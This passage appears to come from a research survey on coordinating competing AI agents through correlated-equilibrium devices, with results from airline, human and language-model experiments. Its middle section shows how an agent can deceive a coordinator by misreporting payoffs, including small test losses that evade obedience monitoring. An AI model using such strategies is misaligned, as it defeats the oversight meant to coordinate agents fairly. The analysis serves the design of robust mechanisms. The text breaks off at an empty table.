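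Im and colleagues call the low rate in the last row an incidental robustness effect. The slack in Chicken suggests that it may arise because an airline would lose much more than the required margin by leaving a surviving equilibrium. The fallback may also contribute, because airlines that revert to first come, first served have no recommendation to disobey.

The number of surviving equilibria grew with the number of aircraft but fell as σ rose. That drop explains why failures became more common, and it may also help explain why ignoring the errors sometimes led to less delay when σ was 100. At that σ, 90% confidence requires a margin of 128 in units of delay cost, which leaves few or no joint actions to choose from.

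### One agent per resource

In September 2026, Im and colleagues found a way to avoid searching all joint actions when agents compete for resources that only one agent should use at a time. Each of n agents either occupies or yields each of r resources, so an agent has 2ʳ possible actions and there are 2ⁿʳ joint actions. If the coordinator considers only assignments that give each resource to exactly one agent, nʳ joint actions remain. For five agents and three resources, this reduces the number from 32,768 to 125.

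The agents can still take any action, so the program keeps the incentive constraints against every deviation, including occupying a resource that belongs to another agent.

In the model, agent i has a cost ρᵢ for each resource it doesn't use and, for each resource it does use, a cost c for every other agent using it. When each resource has one user, an agent that gives up a resource increases its cost by ρᵢ. An agent that starts using an occupied resource increases its cost by c − ρᵢ, because it adds the conflict cost c but no longer has the cost ρᵢ.

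Neither loss depends on which other agent has which resource, so the agent's own recommendation gives it no information that could change its decision. Averaging over the others' recommendations has no effect on the constraint either, so if the constraint holds on average, it holds for every assignment the coordinator might draw. Every CC-CE in this restricted set is therefore a mixture of surviving equilibria. Chicken is different because an agent told to yield does not know whether it would gain or lose by pushing.

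The restricted program has a solution exactly when some agent h satisfies

κₕ ≤ ρₕ, and κⱼ ≤ c − ρⱼ for every other agent j

Agent h must lose enough by giving up a resource, and every other agent must lose enough by entering an occupied one. This condition is sufficient because the coordinator can give all the resources to h. It is necessary because every resource needs a user, and all the other agents must stay out.

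In the experiment with departure corridors, c was 10 and no ρ was above 6, so at 95% confidence the coordinator could trust every operator to stay out of an occupied corridor. Only the first part of the condition could fail, and it did in 20 of the 600 cases. At 99% confidence, κ would be 4.65, and an operator with ρ above 5.35 would lose too little by entering an occupied corridor for the coordinator to trust it to stay out. The coordinator would then have to give that operator all three corridors. With two such operators, the restricted program would have no solution.

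For five operators, the restriction reduced the median computation time from 20 seconds to 0.038 seconds, a 524-fold speed-up. The average cost and fairness were the same as with the full program wherever the researchers could solve both. They present this as an observation without a general guarantee, but in this experiment a short argument explains it:

1. In the full program, an agent with ρ below κ can never be told to occupy a resource, because it would lose at most ρ by leaving. If nobody ever occupied a resource, any agent could gain by taking it, so at least one agent must have ρ of at least κ.
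2. Take any joint action that the full program recommends. If a resource has several users, let only one of them keep it. The others then have a cost of ρ instead of at least c, which is higher. If a resource is empty, give it to an agent with ρ of at least κ.
3. No agent's cost has risen, and the new assignment satisfies every margin, because all operators in the experiment also have c − ρ above κ.

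The restriction therefore doesn't worsen the best achievable result here for any goal that never gets worse when an agent's cost falls. The paper's combination of efficiency and fairness meets this condition.

The number of assignments still grows exponentially with the number of resources. Im and colleagues also avoid this growth when every agent satisfies κᵢ ≤ c − ρᵢ and the coordinator's goal depends only on expected costs. The coordinator then chooses only the expected number of resources for each agent, which must be zero if the agent's ρᵢ is below its κᵢ. To draw an assignment, it can allocate each resource by a separate lottery in which an agent's chance of winning is its expected number divided by r. For 20 agents and ten resources, the full program has 2²⁰⁰ unknowns, the restricted one has about ten trillion, and this version has 20.

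### Which tasks of AI agents fit

None of these experiments involved AI agents, so we can only infer which of the agents' tasks have the right structure. Reserving processor time is a good candidate, as is sharing a test device or software tool that only one agent can use at a time. In each case, a conflict should be worse for every agent than waiting, and how much an agent loses by waiting should not depend on who goes first.

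Permission to edit a file also seems to fit. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that edit different parts of the same file from the same starting version, so whichever saves last erases the other's work. Giving the file to one agent at a time prevents this. Agents could work in parallel more often if they reserved single functions instead of whole files, but that would increase r and therefore the number of assignments.

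Exclusive editing does not prevent every conflict over files, because agents also rely on what they read. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on a live computing cluster. One repaired services that were running a faulty software version, while the other created a test copy of one of those services. The second agent read the version number before the first repaired that service, so the copy ran the faulty version even though the agents had changed different objects.

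Reserving everything an agent reads would prevent such errors but allow little parallel work. In ten workloads with frequent conflicts, Lyu and colleagues found that agents using conventional locks ran only 1.04 times as fast as agents run one after another. A rule of one user per resource would also be stricter than necessary, because many agents can safely read the same file at once.

The method does not fit resources that are useful only in combination. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the dining philosophers problem. Five agents sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. When all five acted at once, between 25% and 90% of runs ended in deadlock, depending on the model. If every agent holds the fork on its left, each fork has exactly one user and nobody can eat. A coordinator would have to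 assign forks in pairs, and how much an agent lost by giving up one fork would depend on whether it had the other.

Shared capacity is another exception. Several agents can usually share a language model's API up to a limit, so assigning the whole service to one agent would waste most of it. *HiveMind* (2026) compares this sharing with an operating system that limits how many programs run at once.

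If the agents competing for such capacity have the same payoffs and margins, and only the number of users matters, the coordinator can use a different shortcut. It chooses a probability for each possible number of users, then picks the users at random. A hundred agents with two actions need 101 unknowns. The shortcut doesn't reduce the highest achievable total payoff, because randomly exchanging the agents' roles in any CC-CE gives another CC-CE with the same total. It can also include outcomes such as mutual yielding, which a mixture of pure equilibria cannot. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) shows that, apart from exceptional cases, such symmetric devices can improve on any symmetric equilibrium in which three or more agents randomise. With two types of agents, 50 of each, the coordinator needs 51 × 51 = 2,601 unknowns, which is still a small program.

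## When agents can mislead the coordinator

The chance constraints treat the coordinator's errors in estimating the agents' objectives as noise. But agents that know their behaviour affects these estimates can act to skew the errors in their favour.

### Looking less tempted

Suppose the coordinator in Chicken uses no margin and maximises the sum of the estimated payoffs. Its estimates are all correct except possibly Agent 1's payoff from pushing while Agent 2 yields. That payoff is 7, so Agent 1 gains t = 1 by pushing instead of yielding, but the coordinator's estimate of this gain, t̂, may differ.

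The constraints after "yield" become t̂ · m ≤ 2r₂ for Agent 1 and m ≤ 2r₁ for Agent 2. For the positive values of t̂ in the table, the best device meets both constraints with equality, so m = 2/(3 + t̂), r₁ = 1/(3 + t̂) and r₂ = t̂/(3 + t̂). The table shows true payoffs.

| Agent 1 seems to get | Both yield | Only 1 pushes | Only 2 pushes | Agent 1 if it obeys | Agent 1 if it always pushes | Agent 2 in these two cases |
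|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 4.60 | 4.20 | 5.60, 1.20 |
| 7 (the truth) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.25, 1.50 |
| 6.5 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 5.71 | 6.00 | 5.00, 1.71 |
| 6.1 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 6.19 | 6.77 | 4.74, 1.94 |
| 5.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 7.00, 0 |

When a coordinator is involved, a player of Chicken benefits from looking cautious, whereas it would otherwise benefit from looking reckless because the other player would back down. If Agent 1 seems to get 8 from pushing, the coordinator has Agent 2 push more often to deter Agent 1 from disobeying, and Agent 1 loses 0.65. If Agent 1 seems to get only 6.5, the coordinator expects it to yield under a weaker threat. Agent 1 then gets 5.71 by obeying and 6 by always pushing, and always pushing leaves Agent 2 with 1.71.

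Agent 1 can overdo this. If it seems to get less than 6, the coordinator concludes that it would never push against an agent that yields. The coordinator then cannot tell Agent 1 to push, so Agent 2 has no reason to yield. The only device left has Agent 2 push every time. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, warn that small changes to a linear program can change its solution drastically. An agent that cannot predict exactly how the coordinator will estimate its payoffs therefore has to keep its apparent payoff well above 6.

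If both agents seem to get 6.5, then two thirds of the time the coordinator tells both to yield. If both obeyed, each would get 5.5, more than under the honest device. But each would gain 0.4 on average by pushing when told to yield, and if both did this, they would get nothing.

An agent may lose little by misleading the coordinator. Suppose the coordinator uses payments to learn t and offers Agent 1 0.75 for yielding. An honest Agent 1 would refuse, but one pretending that t is 0.5 accepts and loses 0.25, or 250 over a test of 1,000 rounds. The new device then gives Agent 1 0.46 more per round than the device based on honest responses, so it recovers the loss after about 540 rounds. Agent 1 gains this much even if it obeys every recommendation, so a coordinator that monitored only obedience would not detect the deception.

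Yorulmaz and Başar rule this out by assumption. Their guarantees require each agent to have no regret within each context, which excludes an agent that gives up 0.25 in every round of a test, because its regret never shrinks. Yet their algorithm later uses what it learns to steer the same agents, which gives any agent that looks ahead a motive to break the assumption.

### Why a safety margin does not help

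The margin that Im and colleagues use covers errors that scatter around the truth, but an agent that misleads the coordinator shifts the estimate in one direction. More data make this worse, because σ falls and the coordinator reduces the margin while the shift remains. In the limit, the coordinator is certain that t is 0.5, uses no margin, and recommends that the agent yield even though the agent gains 0.4 by pushing.

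A large margin stops Agent 1 from understating the value of pushing. With κ = 1, the coordinator can tell Agent 1 to push only if pushing seems to give it at least 7, so after any understatement the coordinator can no longer tell it to push. But Agent 1 can instead exaggerate how much it dislikes collisions. Suppose a collision seems to give it −2 rather than 0, so that it seems to gain 4 rather than 2 by yielding to an agent that pushes. The table shows how much Agent 1 gains from this exaggeration at three margins.

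| Margin κ | Agent 1 if honest | Agent 1 if it exaggerates | Agent 1's best behaviour then | Agent 2 then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.25 | 6.00 | Always push | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 5.00 | 5.76 | Always push | 1.65 |
| 1 | 4.80 | 5.82 | Obey | 4.00 |

The reward for exaggerating a fear of collisions rises from 0.75 without a margin to 1.02 with the largest one. A margin makes the coordinator threaten both agents with more collisions, and an agent that seems afraid of them escapes most of the extra threat.

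The stated confidence is also wrong. It is 84.1% when κ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, but if the estimate contains the ordinary error as well as the exaggeration, the probability that Agent 1 has reason to obey "yield" is only 42%.

A worst-case margin would keep obedience worthwhile if the coordinator had bounds on the payoffs and no agent could influence those bounds. Agents would still have reason to mislead the coordinator within the bounds, because the device's recommendations would still depend on the estimated payoffs.

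### Asking agents for their payoffs

The communication equilibrium applies to agents that know their own payoffs and can lie about them. *An Approach to Communication Equilibria* (Forges, 1986) and *Multistage Games with Communication* (Myerson, 1986) developed the concept. The coordinator first announces how it will turn reports into recommendations. Each agent then privately reports its payoffs, privately receives a recommendation, and acts. In equilibrium, no agent expects to gain by lying about its payoffs, departing from its recommendation, or doing both.

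Let θᵢ be what agent i privately knows about its payoffs, and let z(a | θ̂) be the probability that the coordinator draws joint action a after hearing the reports θ̂. The agent can report some θ̂ᵢ and then play δ(aᵢ) whenever it hears aᵢ, where δ is any rule for turning recommendations into actions. If the others are honest and obedient, it expects

Σ p(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) · z(a | θ̂ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) · uᵢ(δ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ; θᵢ)

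where the sum runs over the joint actions and everything the others might know, and p gives the odds of the latter. The incentive constraints require that no combination of θ̂ᵢ and δ gives more than telling the truth and obeying. They are linear in z, so the coordinator can still use a linear program.

The coordinator can use a simple protocol in which each agent reports everything it knows and the coordinator tells it only what to do. By the revelation principle, which *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) restates, this protocol can reach any outcome that another protocol could, provided that no agent has a reason to send a false or empty message.

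The constraints have to rule out lying and disobeying in combination, because an agent can gain from doing both even when it would gain from neither alone. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai et al., 2015) gives an example with two agents that each choose the beach or the mountain. Agent 1 is indifferent to the outcome, and the mediator sends it to either place at random. Agent 2 gets 0.5 for going to the beach, plus 1 for choosing the same place as Agent 1 if it is sociable, or the other place if it is unsociable. The mediator sends Agent 2 to the beach if it reports that it is sociable, and wherever Agent 1 is not going if it reports that it is unsociable.

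A sociable Agent 2 has an expected payoff of 1 if it reports its type honestly and follows its recommendation. The payoff falls to 0.5 if it only disobeys and to 0.25 if it only lies. But if it claims to be unsociable and then does the opposite of what is recommended, it always meets Agent 1 and its expected payoff rises to 1.25, because the recommendation it receives after lying reveals more about Agent 1.

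### The price of honesty

Suppose that in Chicken, Agent 1 is equally likely to be tempted or calm, and only Agent 1 knows which. Its payoff from pushing against an agent that yields is 7 if it is tempted and 6.5 if it is calm. If the coordinator computed the best device for whichever type Agent 1 reported, a tempted Agent 1 would claim to be calm and always push, getting 6 instead of the 5.25 it would get by reporting truthfully.

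Solving the linear program with all the constraints on lying and disobeying shows that the coordinator can do no better than ignore the report and use the original device with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The average total payoff is then 10.44. The report doesn't help because a device that makes yielding safer for a calm agent also makes pushing safer for a tempted agent that claims to be calm.

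Other games allow more honest reporting. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) gives the exact conditions under which a mediator can use agents' reports in a class of games that includes price competition. In these games, each agent's best action rises with the others' actions, and each agent's private information is independent of the others'. One of the paper's motivating cases is RealPage, whose software combined non-public data from competing American landlords to recommend rents.

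Whether a mediator can use the firms' reports depends on what the firms know. Dai and Merotto prove that when each firm privately knows its own costs, no mediator can use the reports, whatever the odds of high and low costs. A firm with higher costs wants to charge more, but it benefits less when its rivals charge more, because it earns less on each sale. The rival prices that would make honest reports worthwhile are inconsistent with the prices firms would choose after hearing their recommendations.

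Now suppose that each firm privately knows the demand for its product. A firm with higher demand wants to charge more and also benefits more when its rivals do. Communication can then work, but only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. The mediator sets a cutoff and sometimes tells the firms if all of them reported demand below it. A firm that reports high demand faces higher prices from its rivals on average but gets no extra information about them. Firms with low demand still report truthfully because what they learn about their rivals makes up for the lower prices they face.

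In these games, communication never lowers an agent's expected payoff, whatever its private information. But whenever sharing information could raise the total payoff, the need to keep reports honest makes the best attainable total strictly lower than if the mediator could see the agents' information directly.

Dai and Merotto show that agents can still reach the higher total if they decide whether to give the mediator access to their information before they learn it themselves. Operators of AI agents could agree to let a coordinator inspect an agent's objectives before the agent knows which jobs it will compete for. The coordinator would then have to verify that it was seeing the agent's real objectives, because the operator's instructions do not reliably show them.

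Payments can help too. Dai and Merotto contrast their results with a related model by Bonatti and colleagues, in which a designer sells recommendations at prices that depend on the reports. With these prices, requiring honest reports does not make the players worse off in the design that is best for them.

### When the agents are the ones who are uncertain

As mentioned earlier, a Bayes correlated equilibrium deals with uncertainty among the agents themselves. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, start with a state of the world ω, which affects payoffs and which the agents may not know. Each agent also has some private information θᵢ. The coordinator chooses z(a | θ, ω), the probability of each joint action given the state and everything the agents know. This rule is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if

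Σ p(θ, ω) · z(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | θ, ω) · [uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ, ω) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, ω)] ≤ 0

for every agent i, everything θᵢ that it might know, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ. The sum runs over the others' actions, the others' information and the state, and p gives the odds of the information and the state. If there is only one possible state and nobody has private information, this is Aumann's incentive constraint.

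The constraint requires obedience but not honesty, because the coordinator does not need the agents to report what they know. Its recommendations can depend directly on the state and on every agent's information. Bergemann and Morris concede in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information* (2013) that a mediator with such knowledge seems contrived. They use this solution concept because it captures every outcome that could arise in equilibrium, whatever extra information the agents might have.

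A coordinator that knows more than the agents can influence them by choosing what to reveal. In one of Bergemann and Morris's examples, a firm considers an investment that loses 1 in a bad state and gains 0.55 in a good one. The two states are equally likely, so the firm would not invest without more information. A government that wants investment can always recommend it in the good state and recommend it 55% of the time in the bad one. The firm is then just willing to follow the recommendation and invests 77.5% of the time, compared with 50% if it knew the state.

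For the coordinator of a CC-CE, which knows less than the agents, the Bayes correlated equilibrium is a benchmark for what it could achieve if it knew what they know. In the example with a calm or tempted Agent 1, the best rule uses these probabilities:

| | Both yield | Only 1 pushes | Only 2 pushes | Agent 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 is calm | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 5.20 |
| Agent 1 is tempted | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 5.95 |

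Agent 2 does not know whether Agent 1 is calm or tempted, and the risk that Agent 1 is tempted is enough to make Agent 2 yield. The average total is 10.65, compared with 10.44 when the coordinator has to ask Agent 1 whether it is tempted. If the coordinator asked and then followed this rule, a calm Agent 1 would claim to be tempted and get 5.68 instead of 5.20. Earlier, the tempted agent gained by claiming to be calm, so a coordinator cannot correct for lies by assuming that they always go in one direction.

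Bergemann and Morris also describe a coordinator that can neither observe what the agents know nor ask them. It can send each agent a list of actions, one for each thing the agent might know, such as "yield if you are calm, push if you are tempted". An agent can learn more about the others from the whole list than from a single action, which makes the constraints stricter.

### Limiting the influence of each report

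Agents lie to a coordinator because their reports change what it tells the others. In a large population, a coordinator can make each report's effect small. Kearns and colleagues (2015) do this with differential privacy, a technique for publishing results from a database while revealing almost nothing about any one person in it.

Ordinary differential privacy would be too strict, since an agent's own recommendation has to depend on its report. Kearns and colleagues therefore define joint differential privacy, which protects each agent's report only from the other agents. If one agent changes its report, the probability that the others' recommendations fall in any given set may rise by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small constant δ. With ε = 0.05, for example, the factor is about 1.05.

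A mediator with this property gives agents little reason to lie if it also recommends an approximate pure Nash equilibrium of the reported game. The argument has three steps:

1. If an agent is honest and obeys, its payoff is within some small η of the best it could get against the others' actions.
2. If it lies, the others receive almost the same recommendations with almost the same probabilities, so they behave almost as before.
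3. The best response to almost the same behaviour brings almost the same payoff. If payoffs lie between 0 and U, and the mediator fails to find an approximate equilibrium with probability at most β, no agent can gain more than η + U(ε + δ + β) by any mixture of lying and disobeying.

This holds whatever the other agents' payoffs are, so the mediator doesn't need a probability distribution over them. It also makes participation safer for agents that want to keep their payoffs private, because even a group of agents that compare their recommendations learns little about anyone else's payoffs.

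Not every correlated equilibrium works in the first step. In the example of the beach and the mountain, Agent 1's recommendation does not depend on Agent 2's report, so the mediator has perfect joint privacy, yet Agent 2 still gains by lying. The privacy condition does not limit what a liar can learn from its own recommendation. In a pure equilibrium, what the liar learns does not matter, because an agent would have almost no reason to deviate even if it knew what everyone else was going to do.

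Kearns and colleagues build such a mediator for congestion games, in which agents choose among shared resources and care only about how many others use each one. Many AI agents sending jobs to shared servers could fit this description. The mediator simulates the agents taking turns switching to better resources. It adds random noise to the user counts that the simulated agents see, which hides the effect of any single report. The most an agent can gain by lying or disobeying is roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of agents, so halving that gain takes about 16 times as many agents.

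For other large games, their result requires a mediator that can verify reports, so agents can decline to take part but cannot lie. In 2015 they left open whether all large games could do without verification.

The method works only if no agent's action greatly affects another agent's payoff. In Chicken, one agent can reduce the other's payoff from 7 to 0 by pushing instead of yielding, so privacy offers no protection. The mediator also does not choose which equilibrium the agents reach. Kearns and colleagues report that, for general games, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a worthwhile total payoff in an approximate correlated equilibrium unless P = NP. Agents can also still gain a little by deviating. One agent's deviation hardly affects the rest, but the effects could add up if thousands of software agents pursued small gains.

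### What each approach requires and promises

Only the chance-constrained correlated equilibrium (CC-CE) gives a probability that obeying the coordinator is best for an agent. The other approaches identify what is best for an agent on average, given what it knows.

| Approach | What the coordinator must know | What agents report | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-CE | Estimated payoffs and the distribution of its errors | Nothing | Each incentive constraint holds with probability α |
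| Communication equilibrium | The possible payoffs and their odds | Their payoffs | Honesty and obedience are best on average over the other agents' payoffs |
| Bayes correlated equilibrium | The odds of every state, and how to make recommendations depend on the state and the agents' information | Nothing | Obedience is best on average over whatever the agent does not know |
| Private mediator for congestion games | The rules of a game with many agents | Their payoffs | No agent gains more than a small amount on average by lying or disobeying, whatever the others' payoffs |

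The choice between the CC-CE and a communication equilibrium also depends on whether the coordinator can check the agents' reports. *Bayes correlated equilibria, no-regret dynamics in Bayesian games* (2023) calls communication equilibria more natural when it cannot. The paper also describes learning rules that lead agents to such an equilibrium if they learn to have no regret about both their reports and their actions.

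A coordinator with only a few agents and no way to check them can remove the motive for deception by ignoring their behaviour. It would list plausible payoffs from evidence that the agents cannot influence, such as market prices or the cost of a stalled cluster, and use a robust correlated equilibrium for that list. In the example with a calm or tempted Agent 1, the original device is such an equilibrium. Its average total is 0.21 below the benchmark of 10.65, but Agent 1 gains nothing by seeming calmer or more tempted than it is.

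## Testing whether agents obey

A device can make obedience worthwhile for every agent and still fail, because agents may misjudge their incentives, choose carelessly or doubt that the others will obey. In the simulations by Im and colleagues, airlines disobeyed only when they gained by it, so the deviation rates reflect only estimation errors. Finding out how real agents respond to recommendations requires experiments, which economists have so far run mainly with people.

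### People playing Chicken

In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) had 192 people, mostly students, play Chicken. If both players yielded, each got 7. If only one pushed, that player got 9 and the other got 3. If both pushed, both got nothing. These payoffs make t equal to 2 and s equal to 3. Each person played 40 rounds against changing opponents, 20 with private recommendations and 20 without. The instructions gave the probabilities of the recommendations but called the actions X and Y, and did not advise anyone to obey.

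Each person saw recommendations from one of four devices. The last row of the table is a benchmark for people who ignore their recommendations and play the mixed equilibrium. They would yield 60% of the time, so they would appear to obey "yield" at that rate.

| Device | Both yield | Each pushes alone | Both push | Payoff if both obey | Obeyed "yield" | Obeyed "push" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
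| Good | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 6.33 | 73% | 74% |
| Nash | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 6.00 | 78% | 57% |
| Bad | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.80 | 63% | 48% |
| Very good, but not an equilibrium | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 6.80 | 61% | 51% |
| Mixed equilibrium, recommendations ignored | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 5.40 | 60% | 40% |

People clearly responded to the first two devices and barely to the other two. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people typically follow recommendations only when they come from a correlated equilibrium that gives higher payoffs than the available Nash equilibria. The bad device is also a correlated equilibrium, so it was not enough that obeying was each player's best choice if the others obeyed.

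Even the good device raised the average payoff only slightly, from 5.39 without recommendations to 5.44. Both players obeyed in only 53% of rounds.

These results fit poorly with a method that derives its confidence from how much an agent would lose by deviating. If the other player obeys, someone told to push loses 2 by yielding under either the good device or the Nash device, but obedience was 74% under the good device and 57% under the Nash device. Someone told to yield loses only 0.5 by pushing under the good device and 3 under the bad one, yet people obeyed the good one more.

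One reason is that the other player often did not obey. The next table shows the deviation gains recalculated with the obedience rates that Duffy and Feltovich measured.

| Device | After "yield", if the other obeys | After "yield", as others behaved | After "push", if the other obeys | After "push", as others behaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| Nash | −3.0 | −0.8 | −2.0 | −0.9 |
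| Bad | −3.0 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Very good | +1.4 | 0.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

Under the bad device, disobedience removed the whole incentive to push when told to. This is consistent with Duffy and Feltovich's own comparison of earnings under that device, in which people earned more by obeying "yield" but did not clearly benefit from obeying "push". Duffy and Feltovich also found that people obeyed more after obeying had benefited them, although past success explained little of the variation.

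In an earlier experiment that Duffy and Feltovich describe, Timothy Cason and Tridib Sharma found that people playing Chicken obeyed about 80% of the time, and usually more when they played against a computer that always obeyed. Cason and Sharma traced the remaining disobedience to concern for the other player's payoff, doubt about what the other player would do, and mistakes.

### Public and private recommendations

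A device that only alternates between the two pure equilibria does not need to keep its recommendations private, and people might find it easier to follow. Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, using payoffs that made both kinds of device equally attractive. Mutual yielding gave each player 14, a lone pusher got 17 and the other player 11, and a collision gave each player 2. The public device alternated between the two pure equilibria, and the private one gave equal chances to the three outcomes without a collision, so obedient players could expect 14 from either device. Six groups of eight people used each device for 20 rounds.

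| Device | Loss from disobeying "yield" | Obeyed "yield" | Loss from disobeying "push" | Obeyed "push" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 9 | 88% | 3 | 69% |
| Private | 3 | 75% | 3 | 65% |

The only clear difference between the devices was that people obeyed "yield" more often under the public one, where disobeying it also made them lose three times as much. In this case, a larger loss went with more obedience. But under the private device, disobeying either recommendation meant a loss of 3, and people still seemed more willing to yield than to push, though the evidence for this difference is weak. Bone and colleagues suggest that yielding looks safe because it never brings less than 11.

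The 75% is weak evidence of obedience, because people who ignored the private device could have produced the same figure by playing the game's mixed equilibrium, in which each player yields three quarters of the time. A better measure is how much more often people yield when told to yield than when told to push. An agent that ignores its recommendations would score zero on this measure, and one that always obeys would score 100. Under the private device, people yielded 75% of the time when told to yield and 35% when told to push, a difference of 41 percentage points before rounding. The difference was 57 points under the public device. In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, it was 47 points for the good device, 34 for the Nash device, and 11 or 12 for the other two.

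### People as designers

In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024) asked 100 students to design devices that gave recommendations to software players. The players obeyed exactly when obeying was in their interest. Students set the odds of the recommendations by colouring the two halves of 24 balls, and had five attempts at each game. They earned money only if the players would follow every recommendation, and earned more if the worse-off player did better.

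One of the games was Chicken with t = 1 and s = 2, for which the best device again has probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Within five attempts, 96% of the students found some correlated equilibrium and 30% found the best one. In a second version of Chicken, with t = 1 and s = 1, the figures were 93% and 18%. Students at first recommended mutual yielding too often. Later they tended to recommend it too rarely, which lowers the players' payoffs but gives them a stronger reason to obey. So the operators of AI agents can probably understand why a device is worth obeying, even if they need a linear program to find the best one.

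### What language models have been tested on

No published experiment seems to have given language models private recommendations from a known correlated device and measured how often the models obey. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) simulates traffic with private recommendations, but its drivers follow the recommendations by construction.

The nearest relative is a study of sellers. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, entered automated sellers in a competition whose buyers were a changing mix of AI agents and people. In each of 20 rounds, the seller knew whether a product was good and could recommend it. It recommended every good product and a share q of the bad ones. A rational buyer obeys such recommendations as long as

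q ≤ p/(1 − p) · (v/c − 1)

where p is the share of good products, v is what a good one is worth and c is the price. If half the products are good and a good one is worth three times its price, the limit is 2, so the buyer should obey even a seller that recommends everything.

Galat and Rizoiu fixed their analysis in advance and randomly assigned one of five values of q in 7,391 games. When buyers stood to gain by obeying a seller that recommended every product, this policy raised sales to 81% of the maximum, from 61% when the seller recommended only the good products. The increase was 52% of what perfectly rational buyers would have produced. When buyers did not stand to gain by obeying, recommending every product lowered sales by about 7 percentage points. Purchases also fell more over the course of a game when the seller recommended everything than when it was honest.

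Galat and Rizoiu later noticed, in a comparison without random assignment, that recommending everything did worse than their earlier policy when the limit was between 1 and 2, and better when it was above 2. This suggests that buyers need more than a bare incentive to obey, and a safety margin provides that extra incentive. But each game had only one buyer, so no buyer had to consider whether another agent would obey.

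In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), most language models playing Chicken without recommendations at first yielded 90% of the time, which is the mixed equilibrium of that version of the game. A coordinator that told such a model to yield would record 90% obedience even if the recommendation had no effect. After learning how similar the other player was to them, most models yielded more often, usually every time. This would be a problem for a coordinator if a model kept yielding after being told to push.

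### Better actions more often, not always

Quantal response models describe agents that choose better actions more often than worse ones. In the standard logit version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βv), where v is its expected payoff and β measures how reliably the agent chooses better actions. An agent that would lose 0.5 by deviating does so with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.5β)), which is 27% for β = 2 and 0.7% for β = 10.

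In a logit equilibrium, agents randomise independently. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) drops that restriction by loosening the incentive constraints of a correlated equilibrium. The left-hand side of each constraint can be as high as a nonnegative slack γ, which can differ by agent and action. A safety margin would instead tighten the constraints. Many distributions satisfy the loosened constraints, and the correlated quantal response equilibrium is the one closest to giving every joint action the same probability. With enough slack, all joint actions become equally likely.

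Zhao and colleagues collected 201,600 decisions from six OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, in twelve games with two actions per player. They added existing data on people playing the same games and had the models play some larger games. For each set of players, they chose the slack that best reproduced the observed play. The table shows how far the predictions were from the data, where zero is a perfect fit.

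| Players | Correlated quantal response | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Two models | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| One person and one model | 0.100 | 0.089 |
| Three models, in a three-action game | 0.495 | 0.632 |

For two models, the new concept improved the fit by only 3%, and both concepts fitted models' play far worse than people's. In a game where each player has two actions, the correlated version can adjust four slacks, while the logit version adjusts only β. This gives the correlated version an advantage, because Zhao and colleagues measured the fit on the same data they used to choose these numbers. The row with one person and one model combines separate records, since the two never played each other.

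The models received no recommendation or other shared signal, which is the main limitation for a coordinator. The fitted slack therefore describes how their play departs from equilibrium, not how often they disobey recommendations. Noise does appear to differ greatly between models and games. In one three-action game, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini reached the only pure equilibrium 98–99% of the time when playing themselves or each other.

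### Mediators that act for agents

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with a mediator that can act for them rather than only recommend moves. Each agent can delegate its move to the mediator. The mediator then acts for all the agents that have delegated, following a published plan that depends on which agents they are, so they can no longer deviate.

This makes the mediator much more powerful than a coordinator. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used in *CoopEval*, an agent always gets 1 more by defecting, so no agent would obey a recommendation to cooperate. But a mediator can promise to cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of the delegator if only one does. If the other agent delegates, an agent then gets 2 by delegating and only 1 by staying out.

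In the Chicken game with payoffs 6, 7, 2 and 0, a mediator could yield on behalf of both agents if both delegated to it, and push on behalf of an agent that delegated alone. Each agent would get 6 if both delegated, more than the 5.25 from the best device, and at most 2 if it alone stayed out. The incentive to delegate is therefore 4, whereas no device can give an agent told to push an incentive to obey above 1. But the owners would have to let the mediator control their agents' moves.

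Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B in four social dilemmas, where each agent is tempted to act against the common interest. In one condition, the agents first proposed mediators and voted on them. In another, they proposed contracts, which specify payments between agents based on their actions. The scores below are scaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

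| | No mechanism | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
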